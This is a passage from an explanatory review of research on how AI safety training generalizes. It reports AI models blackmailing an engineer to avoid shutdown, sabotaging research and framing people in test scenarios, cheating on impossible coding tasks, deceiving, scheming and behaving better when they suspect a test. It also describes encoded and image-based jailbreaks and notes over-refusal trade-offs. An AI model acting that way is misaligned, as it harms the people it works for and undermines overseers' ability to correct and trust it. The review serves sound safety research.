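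All four constitutions led to refusals, but the reasons differed. When a user asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, the original model listed more than 35 ways. After three rounds of rewriting, the reason in the consequentialist answer was that this would do more harm than good, and in the deontological answer it was the coworker's inviolable dignity. The virtuous answer was based on the assistant's own honesty and integrity, and the subordinate answer on the values that keep a workplace healthy.

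The table shows harmful-response rates on HarmBench. The columns for chemical and biological requests and for misinformation cover categories that the researchers kept out of that model's training.

| Constitution | Broad training: all requests | Harassment only: all requests | Harassment only: chemical and biological | Illegal acts only: all requests | Illegal acts only: misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
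| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 44.3% | 9.5% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% | 13.3% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 44.3% | 19.4% | 28.9% |
| Model without safety training | 92.1% | 92.1% | 97.6% | 92.1% | 90.7% |

Even the least safe narrow model, trained on harassment with the subordinate constitution, gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. That figure includes harassment requests, but the rate fell almost as much, by 53 points, on chemical and biological requests alone. Most of the improvement therefore transferred to other kinds of harm.

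The transfer was incomplete, though. After harassment training, the models still gave harmful answers to 32 to 44 percent of chemical and biological requests, compared with 8 to 14 percent after broad training. Training on illegal acts worked much better overall, perhaps because illegal acts have more in common with the rest of HarmBench and because the filter for those examples removed only misinformation.

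The study did not test the models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues' model, trained on similar data, refused many such requests, so these models may also have learned to refuse too much. The study also lacked a comparison model trained on 1,000 ordinary instructions, but this seems unlikely to matter much. Ordinary instructions made Llama 2 more harmful in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and a fall of 50 points or more is hard to explain without the safety examples.

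Del Pinal and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of the constitutions changed with the kind of training. The virtuous constitution was safest after broad training, but the consequentialist one was safest after training on harassment alone. They conclude that developers should choose a set of principles partly by how well it carries over to unfamiliar cases. The advice is sensible, but they trained each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller changes in rank. The subordinate constitution did worst overall in all three kinds of training. That could be a problem for developers who want AI systems to defer to humans, though a constitution modeled on slavery may not be the best form of deference.

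### Whether each model adopted an ethical theory

Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether the ethical theories had made a difference or all this training had just made the models act more like a generic "good assistant". They asked the models whether each of 360 statements was something they would say. The statements expressed or contradicted utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism), deontology, virtue ethics or deference to authority. An AI judge classified each reply as agreeing with the theory, disagreeing or ambiguous.

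The researchers argue that if the training had only produced a generic good assistant, the models should not have favored the particular theories behind their constitutions. The table shows how often the models trained on harassment agreed with each theory.

| Model | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 63% | 61% | 93% | 57% |
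| Deontological | 96% | 35% | 89% | 53% |
| Consequentialist | 32% | 84% | 76% | 38% |
| Virtuous | 65% | 47% | 95% | 47% |
| Subordinate | 79% | 60% | 89% | 68% |

The deontological and consequentialist models moved in opposite directions, as expected. Neither had seen any questions about ethical theory, only requests to harass people and ordinary instructions. To measure how specific such changes were, the researchers calculated a score they call "constitutional voice":

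V = (change in agreement with the model's own theory) − (average change for the other three)

After training on harassment, the deontological model's agreement with deontology rose by 33 points. Its agreement with the other three theories changed by −26, −4 and −3.3 points, an average of −11.1. V is the difference between 33 and −11.1, or 44.1. A score near zero would mean that training changed agreement with every theory by about the same amount. Across all three kinds of training, V was between 20 and 49 for the deontological and consequentialist constitutions, and between −3 and 17 for the other two.

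The virtuous models had little room to show an effect because the original model already agreed with 93 percent of the virtue-ethics statements. The subordinate results were also weaker. After harassment training, agreement with deontology rose more than agreement with deference. After broad training, the subordinate model agreed with only 33 percent of the deference statements, compared with 57 percent for the original model. It mostly hedged and explicitly disagreed with only 5 percent of them, but it hardly disagreed with any of the other theories either.

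Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that narrow training can bring out a specific ethical persona. They take this as support for the persona selection model, which holds that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining. The results do show that something more specific than general niceness carried over from harassment to abstract ethics.

But that may have been mostly vocabulary. The deontological answer about the coworker, for example, included the claim that the rightness of an action doesn't depend on its results. Many of the test statements make nearly the same claim, so a model could agree with them because it had learned to talk that way. Researchers could test whether a model reasons like a deontologist by giving it practical dilemmas, written without philosophical language, in which the theories recommend different actions.

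The generic explanation may also still be right about safety. All four constitutions taught the models to refuse, and refusals could have spread to new topics for the same reason in each case, with the theory supplying only the justification. The persona test can't rule this out because it measured opinions, not the refusals that HarmBench measured.

### Rewarding good traits during reinforcement learning

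In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether good behavior carries over between tasks much less alike than refusing harassment and refusing help with chemical weapons, which both involve harmful requests. They trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate example answers.

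The researchers defined 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, from medicine and law to creative writing. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and these criteria determined the reward.

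In one example, the assistant has cited a clinical trial of curcumin for Crohn's disease, and the user can't find it. A good answer retracts the claim and doesn't invent another source. In another, a user wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for an important visit in 50 minutes. The criteria favor a workaround over updating every robot's software. The researchers designed the conversations so that neither general helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough.

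These conversations made up 5 percent of the training mix, and OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard data.

The training worked as intended: on new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The researchers then ran 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, covering deception, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded to get a high score without doing the task), safety, health advice and other topics.

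The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of the 53 evaluations, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on 3.

Unlike many of the earlier studies, this one controls for extra training by comparing the model with an equally trained baseline. But the comparison doesn't show whether the trait data made the model better than it was at the start. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach reward hacking and deception, so the trait data may partly have kept the model from getting worse. Preventing that decline would be just as useful to a developer, but it would be weaker evidence of emergent alignment.

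### From health conversations to computer code

The full trait dataset covered so many domains that some of its conversations may have resembled the evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained two more models, one of them on trait data with all the health and science conversations removed. That model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations by about as much as the original trait-trained model.

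The other model's trait data covered only health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. The table gives four of the results, and higher scores are better.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only trait data |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
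| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The coding result is the most striking because cheating on a programming test is very different from giving medical advice. The coding tasks could not be solved honestly, so a model had to either admit failure or cheat. With a score of 0.400, the model still cheated often.

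This experiment is the reverse of those in which bad medical advice caused broad misalignment. Its training data covered one topic but could reward several kinds of good behavior, such as admitting to a false citation or warning about the risks of stopping a medication. Admitting that a clinical trial may not exist and admitting that a coding task is impossible both require honesty. The experiment therefore shows that traits can carry over between topics, but not that training one trait, such as honesty, improves an unrelated one, such as fairness.

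Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their evaluations may share underlying traits with the training data, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. That is reasonable, because general honesty would be valuable even if it didn't make a model fairer. They could test how far the transfer goes by training on one trait in one domain and checking which other traits improve.

### Rewards, refusals and ability

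To test whether the gains came from the subject matter of the new conversations rather than from rewarding good behavior in them, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Exposure to difficult ethical situations was therefore not enough to produce the gains without the reward for good behavior.

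Alternatively, the model may have mostly learned to refuse. Refusals and partial refusals rose from 13.2 percent in the baseline to 23.9 percent in the trait-trained model on a set of alignment evaluations, and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats.

The researchers then looked only at prompts that neither model had refused. The trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that refusals don't explain the overall improvement.

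However, seven of those 20 evaluations test the trained traits themselves. The average gain was about 0.20 on those seven and only about 0.06 on the other 13. The next table shows how much the results varied.

| Evaluation | Refusals: baseline → trait-trained | Score change when neither model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trained traits (average) | 2.9% → 5.2% | +0.199 |
| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% → 1.7% | +0.218 |
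| Emotional reliance | 7.0% → 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% → 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% → 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for models | 13.5% → 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | −0.003 |

For the last two evaluations, the model's behavior hardly changed when it didn't refuse, so any improvement probably came mostly from refusing more often. Refusing to take part in a deceptive plan may be the right response, though. Leaving out refused prompts removes some of the hardest cases, where the two models may have differed most. Still, these results better support the claim that the model refuses more in situations that invite deception than the claim that it deceives less.

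The coding result passes this check, since refusals fell while the score rose. But it seems to depend on how the researchers measured reward hacking. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, the baseline and the trait-trained model misbehaved about equally often (49.7 and 47.3 percent). In the same analysis, misbehavior on the anti-scheming tests fell from 68.0 to 39.4 percent, whereas the comparison without refusals had shown almost no change. Differences in scoring may explain both contradictions, but the contradictions are a reason not to rely heavily on any single evaluation.

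Trait training did not reduce the model's ability. The trait-trained model answered 76.2 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the baseline, and its score on realistic software tasks rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent. These gains make the alignment results slightly harder to interpret, because a more capable model may also do better on some alignment evaluations, such as those that test factual accuracy.

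### Resistance to harmful prompts and further training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behavior would persist when instructions placed before health questions told the model to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell about half as much, from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to instructions to be a careful medical adviser, so the trait-trained model had not just become worse at adopting a role.

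In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. On two health tests, the trait-trained model's score fell by an average of 0.26 points and the comparison model's by 0.33. The gap was much larger on three broader alignment tests, where the trait-trained model lost an average of 0.10 points and the comparison model lost 0.36. The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice but became much less misaligned in other ways than the comparison model.

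This experiment's comparison model was a weaker control than the usual baseline because it had not gone through any reinforcement learning. The trait-trained model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning could therefore have come from the trait data or from the other 95 percent of its training. Jagadeesh and colleagues point this out and suggest that a large amount of reinforcement learning might entrench good behavior in general. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, similar resistance disappeared once the good and bad answers were about the same length. Repeating the harmful fine-tuning on the usual baseline would show whether the trait data helped.

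### How closely alignment evaluations agree

If one general disposition lay behind good behavior, models that did well on one alignment evaluation should usually do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares how the two rank the same models:

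ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. This form applies when there are no ties. A value of 1 means both evaluations put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107. For 13 models, this means that a model's ranks on two evaluations typically differ by about 5.0 places, compared with 5.3 for random orders. A model's rank on one alignment evaluation is therefore usually a very weak predictor of its rank on another. Even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly.

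The average is still higher than chance would produce. When the researchers shuffled the scores 10,000 times, 95 percent of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. They also found that the best single underlying factor explained 28.2 percent of the variation in the real scores, compared with 15 to 21 percent in the shuffled data.

Part of this pattern reflects general ability, since more capable models do better on some alignment evaluations. After the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063, though the main factor still explained about the same share. These figures come from only 13 models, all from one company, so they may not hold for other developers' models.

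Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret the results as support for shared behavioral tendencies. The results support a small common component, but most of the variation between these models was specific to particular evaluations or groups of evaluations. The EMERGE results suggested a larger common component, but EMERGE measured the effects of deliberately harmful training, while OpenAI's released models differ in many ways at once.

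A weak correlation between behaviors across released models doesn't contradict the training results. OpenAI may have fixed deception in one model and sycophancy in another, so the models would rank differently on the two behaviors. Training that rewards many good traits could still improve both. The training experiments are better evidence that behaviors can change together, though the correlations suggest that they often don't in ordinary development.

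### Whether models behave well because they suspect a test

A model may behave better in an evaluation because it suspects that it is being tested. This is a serious problem for studies of generalization, because a model that learned to behave well only when a situation looks like a test could still earn a high reward in training and score well afterward, even on evaluations with completely different topics.

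Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

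Considering the possibility that it is being tested doesn't always change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which looked for signs of test awareness inside the model. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, these signs appeared connected to a concrete choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

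Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested can improve a model's behavior. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, reports that suppressing this awareness led to more covert harmful behavior, while adding it led to less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

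Test awareness probably doesn't explain Del Pinal and colleagues' results, since a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 short examples is unlikely to reason much about why a user is asking. It is a bigger concern for OpenAI's experiment. A language model wrote the trait conversations as difficult ethical situations, much like those in many alignment evaluations. The trained model could have learned to behave especially well whenever a conversation seemed artificial in this way. The control model, trained with a helpfulness reward, doesn't rule this out, because it was trained on the same conversations but got no special reward for good behavior in them.

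Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at the 16 of their 53 evaluations that use data from real use of OpenAI's products, processed to protect privacy. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of these, so the improvement isn't limited to artificial prompts. But the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 percentage points. The average across all 53 was 9.1, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37, roughly three times as large.

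Test awareness could explain that difference, but so could other factors. The baseline may already have done well on realistic prompts, leaving less room for improvement, and the two groups of evaluations measure different behaviors. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their results don't rule out test awareness as a contributing factor. The 3.6-point gain is probably a better guide to what users would notice than the 9.1-point gain.

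The researchers also checked whether the trait-trained model had become better at hiding bad behavior. A separate model read its reasoning in three of the evaluations and tried to detect misbehavior. It did so at least as well as it did for the baseline model in all three, and clearly better on the anti-scheming tests. This is evidence that training did not mainly teach the model to conceal its plans, but a model can reason openly and still behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

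A more direct experiment would find the internal signals that become active when a model detects signs of a test, suppress them in both the baseline and the trait-trained model, and repeat the evaluations. If the trait-trained model kept most of its advantage, test awareness would not be the main cause. If most of the advantage disappeared, the model would have learned to behave well when tested, and its improvement on coding tasks after health training would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves with real users.

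## From chat training to tool use, images and encoded text

OpenAI's trait training carried over from health conversations to coding tasks. Anthropic has tried to achieve a similar generalization, from chats in which a model advises someone to situations in which it acts on its own with tools, because ordinary safety training had failed to carry over in this way.

In 2025, Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed him.

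### Why Claude 4 misbehaved with tools

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents. Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in open models, which often made unsafe tool calls in response to requests they had refused in chat.

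Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the bad behavior. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have caused it, or safety training might have left a gap. In the last case, a model in an unfamiliar situation would fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

The researchers favor the explanation that the safety training left a gap. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests the safety training was partly tied to the name. They also found that further reinforcement learning improved their experimental models' behavior. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about whether training for skills like coding had contributed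 to the misbehavior.

### Refusals close to the test, with and without reasons

The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of "honeypots", in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The test used three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22 percent of the time, averaged across the three.

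Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never took the bait lowered the rate only to 15 percent, a poor result given how closely the training data resembled the test.

Next, the researchers added instructions to Claude's system prompt while it wrote the responses, for example to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without being told to. The rate fell to about 3 percent.

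The two kinds of response reached the same decision through different reasoning. In a transcript made without the extra instructions, an AI that inspects fishing boats declines to sabotage a competitor, but mostly reasons about how its thorough inspections serve its goals. In a transcript made with them, an AI tempted to alter performance data reasons about its obligations, noting that doing so would be falsification, that it opposes deception, and that it should raise its objections through proper channels.

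| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good decisions in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this fairly well, since repeating some of the runs with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results. But the extra instructions could have changed more than the reasoning. The researchers also report that misalignment fell further when the training prompts kept an instruction to "stop at nothing" and were followed by a well-behaved response. In that case, the model may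 have benefited from learning to behave well despite pressure from the prompt, rather than from learning why blackmail is wrong.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the last dataset in the table, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It says the decision belongs to the operations teams and leadership, and suggests ways to speed up approvals without reducing oversight.

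Training on 3 million tokens of these advice chats matched the result of training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In the blackmail test, the trained model listed its options, including using the affair, and decided to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it through a legitimate process. None of the advice chats showed an AI that had tools and faced its own shutdown.

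This is some of the best evidence that safety training in chat can carry over to tool use. The format and the AI's role were new in the test, but the result is less surprising because the moral problem was much the same as in training. To generate the advice data, the researchers started with a description of the behavior that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles. Many of the users in that data could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or getting around oversight.

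The transfer also depended heavily on how good the advice was. In the final step of producing the data, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it to fit better. The constitution is Anthropic's document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training at all. So the ethical subject matter of the chats alone doesn't explain the transfer to tool use. We don't know which features of the rewritten answers made the difference.

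### What training close to the test missed

Training on the test-like scenarios eventually reduced misalignment on the honeypots to about 1 percent, but it did not reduce misalignment on a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of behavior. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behavior.

This is the study's most important negative result. A developer who trained on test-like scenarios and then ran the honeypots would see a nearly perfect score and could easily conclude that the model had become trustworthy. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

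Anthropic trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like scenarios. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, but it supports the same conclusion.

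### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

Anthropic also tried training without example conversations that show the desired behavior. Instead, the model learned to predict documents about how an AI should behave, which looked like ordinary blog posts, podcast transcripts and similar texts. Researchers call this midtraining when it comes between pretraining and post-training.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents discussing Claude's constitution. A large set of both, followed by fine-tuning on generic chats, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations, so this training data differed more from the test than the advice data did. However, a model that blackmails someone 19 percent of the time is still badly misaligned.

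The researchers wrote about 12,000 stories about characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stay calm under criticism. Adding these stories reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. It is unclear what made the stories work, and the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have done as well.

They also checked whether the models had merely memorized the constitution. Models that recalled its content better tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. This isn't strong evidence, because training on more documents would be expected to improve both recall and behavior even if one had no effect on the other. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests that the learning was incomplete.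 This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Tools that the model never needed

A simpler change was to add tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to existing safety training tasks. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks for harmlessness had consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the users' messages the same, but some of the new system prompts described situations in which helping with the harmful request might be acceptable. A model trained partly on the new versions improved faster on the honeypots, even though it never had to use a tool in training.

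A possible reason is that "don't cause harm" and "don't cause harm when there are no tools around" both fit chat-only training data, and adding irrelevant tools rules out the second. But the tools and the system prompts changed together, so either could have been responsible. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the paper's introduction says the change "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment, while its results section describes a small but significant improvement.

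### Midtraining on open models

Because these experiments used Anthropic's own models and data, outsiders can't repeat them exactly. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), three of whose authors also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a similar method in which a model trains first on documents about a specification of how it should behave, and then on a limited set of examples. The paper found that when the examples fit more than one interpretation, the documents can influence what the model learns from them.

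In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this effect is on open models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. The AI can either follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews or choose the cheapest crew. They trained some copies of a model on documents describing the first motive and other copies on documents describing the second. They then trained the copies on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples gave no evidence about which motive was right.

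When the two motives later conflicted, the copy of GLM-4.5-Air trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the copy trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. This result confirms the main idea of *Model Spec Midtraining* in a setting where the model had no relevant knowledge from pretraining.

The effect was also fragile. The researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents. The profit model's rate fell to 46 percent. In conversation, the charter model's answers still showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

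Transfer was weaker still for rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. The examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five perfectly with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. These gains came partly from documents that showed an AI applying the two clauses, and they shrank when the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions of AIs that follow the clauses.

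In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, fine-tuning on some rules made models follow the other rules less. Baines and colleagues ran most combinations only once, and choosing trading crews is far simpler than behaving ethically. They also acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the hope that a model can read a description of good character and then fill in all the behavior its examples left out.

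OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an even less encouraging result. The researchers used three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents from *Alignment Pretraining* about AIs that choose well, and another on the same number from that paper about AIs that choose badly. The third skipped this step. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

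On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies of the model ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, there was no consistent difference between the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs, and on one benchmark the latter behaved better. On agent tests, which included opportunities to scheme or cheat on impossible coding tasks, all three copies had about the same average score.

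OpenAI used about 340 million tokens for each kind of document, and Anthropic's largest sets were of similar size, so the amount of text doesn't explain why Anthropic got better results. The content of the documents and the later training both differed. Anthropic followed its documents with chats in the style of its real assistant and, in some runs, with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

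Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good documents helped, so the two companies disagree less about blackmail than about whether such training improves behavior more widely. Anthropic found improvements on broader audits that lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded the same good behavior that the documents encouraged. Documents seem to help when later training reinforces the same behavior, and to lose much of their influence when later training is neutral or discourages it.

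### Safety reasoning in other languages and encoded text

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes another way to teach a model both actions and the reasons for them. Researchers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy into the model's prompt, have it reason about a request and answer it, and keep the good results. Before training on these results, they delete the policy from the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall the policy and reason about it. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a reward model that is given the policy scores the answers.

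This could help generalization because the model learns the rule itself and doesn't have to infer it from examples that also fit narrower rules.

OpenAI tested whether the reasoning carries over to languages and encoded text left out of the safety training. It reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but its announcement gives no numbers for this test. In one example from the announcement, a user sends o1, an early reasoning model, an encoded request for payment methods that the police can't trace. In its written reasoning, the model decodes the request, identifies the user's attempt to trick it, considers the policy and refuses.

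The example suggests a fairly simple explanation for the transfer. Once the model has decoded the request, it is reasoning about ordinary English text, which its safety training covered, so it never has to recognize harm in the encoded form. A reasoning model could handle a request in Swahili the same way by translating it first, and models in *GRPO Beyond English* often did reason in English about problems in other languages. If this is right, safety depends on how well the model can use reasoning to convert an unfamiliar input into a familiar one. This explanation fits the comprehension hypothesis without requiring the model to have a concept of harm that works in every format.

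OpenAI also compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 model resisted jailbreaks better while refusing fewer harmless requests, so it had not just become more cautious. But these models differ in many ways besides deliberative alignment, and the comparison can't separate the effect of learning the policy from the effect of having time to reason.

In his commentary *On Deliberative Alignment*, thezvi praised the results but pointed out that people had designed the jailbreaks in these tests to work on models without such reasoning. Attackers could develop new ones aimed at the reasoning itself. He also argued that the method teaches a model to follow written rules, which would do little to stop an AI with bad goals from deceiving people in ways the rules don't mention.

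Later studies have found limits closer to OpenAI's own claims. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that weaker models that learn this kind of reasoning from a stronger one can keep unsafe behavior from their base model. Baines and colleagues saw a more direct mismatch between reasoning and action. After reinforcement learning on the ambiguous crew assignments, a model trained on charter documents often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

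A small, five-week course project also offers limited evidence that safety reasoning learned in English doesn't always carry over completely to other languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* extended a method that trains reasoning models on about 1,000 safety examples. Translating the written reasoning in those examples made models safer than English-only training did, often even when the test was in English.

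### From text to images

Models that accept images offer a different test, because most safety training uses only text. In many of these models, an image encoder V converts the picture into numbers, and a projection P converts those into the same kind of representation that the language model L uses for words:

answer = L(text, P(V(image)))

Every input passes through the language model, so training that part on text might also protect against harmful images. Ordinary safety training had not done this reliably. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model of this type. It gave harmful answers 76 percent of the time on one benchmark that combines images with text.

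The researchers then tried "unlearning", which trains the model away from harmful answers. They changed only the language model and minimized

loss = −0.5 × (error on harmful answers) + (error on refusals) + (change on ordinary requests)

The minus sign means that training makes harmful answers less likely. The second term trains the model to refuse, and the third, a KL divergence from the original model, keeps its other behavior the same. The table shows harmful-response rates for LLaVA-1.5 after different kinds of training.

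| Training | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces (images and text) | miniJailBreakV (images and text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning, FigStep images and text | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| SFT, FigStep images and text | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| SFT, JailbreakV images and text | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text-only unlearning gave the lowest rate in every column, though its training data contained no images. It worked even better in a newer version, LLaVA-1.6, where the rates on the two image benchmarks fell from 54.9 to 2.1 percent and from 40.7 to 1.6 percent.

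Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that adding images to the training data brings no benefit and can take six times as much computing, but this conclusion is too broad. Poor results from training on FigStep may reflect the dataset's lack of variety, since its harmful requests all appear as writing inside images. Even plain supervised fine-tuning on the more varied JailbreakV data came close to text-only unlearning on one of the two image benchmarks.

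The two FigStep rows compare training methods that used the same harmful data. Unlearning led to less than half as many harmful answers on Jailbreak in Pieces as supervised fine-tuning did. Similarly, in the toxicity experiments, DPO carried over to other languages, but training the model to imitate good examples did not. Directly lowering the probability of bad outputs may transfer better because the outputs stay similar when the inputs change. For example, a harmful answer to a picture is still English text, much like a harmful answer to a written question.

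Two years later, *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the same form of unlearning on three models that combine images and text in different ways, and found less complete transfer. In LLaVA-1.5, training on text again protected well against harmful images, with a harmful-response rate of 0.4 percent. Training on images protected less well against text, with a rate of 13.9 percent. How well the training transferred also depended on how a model combined the two kinds of input.

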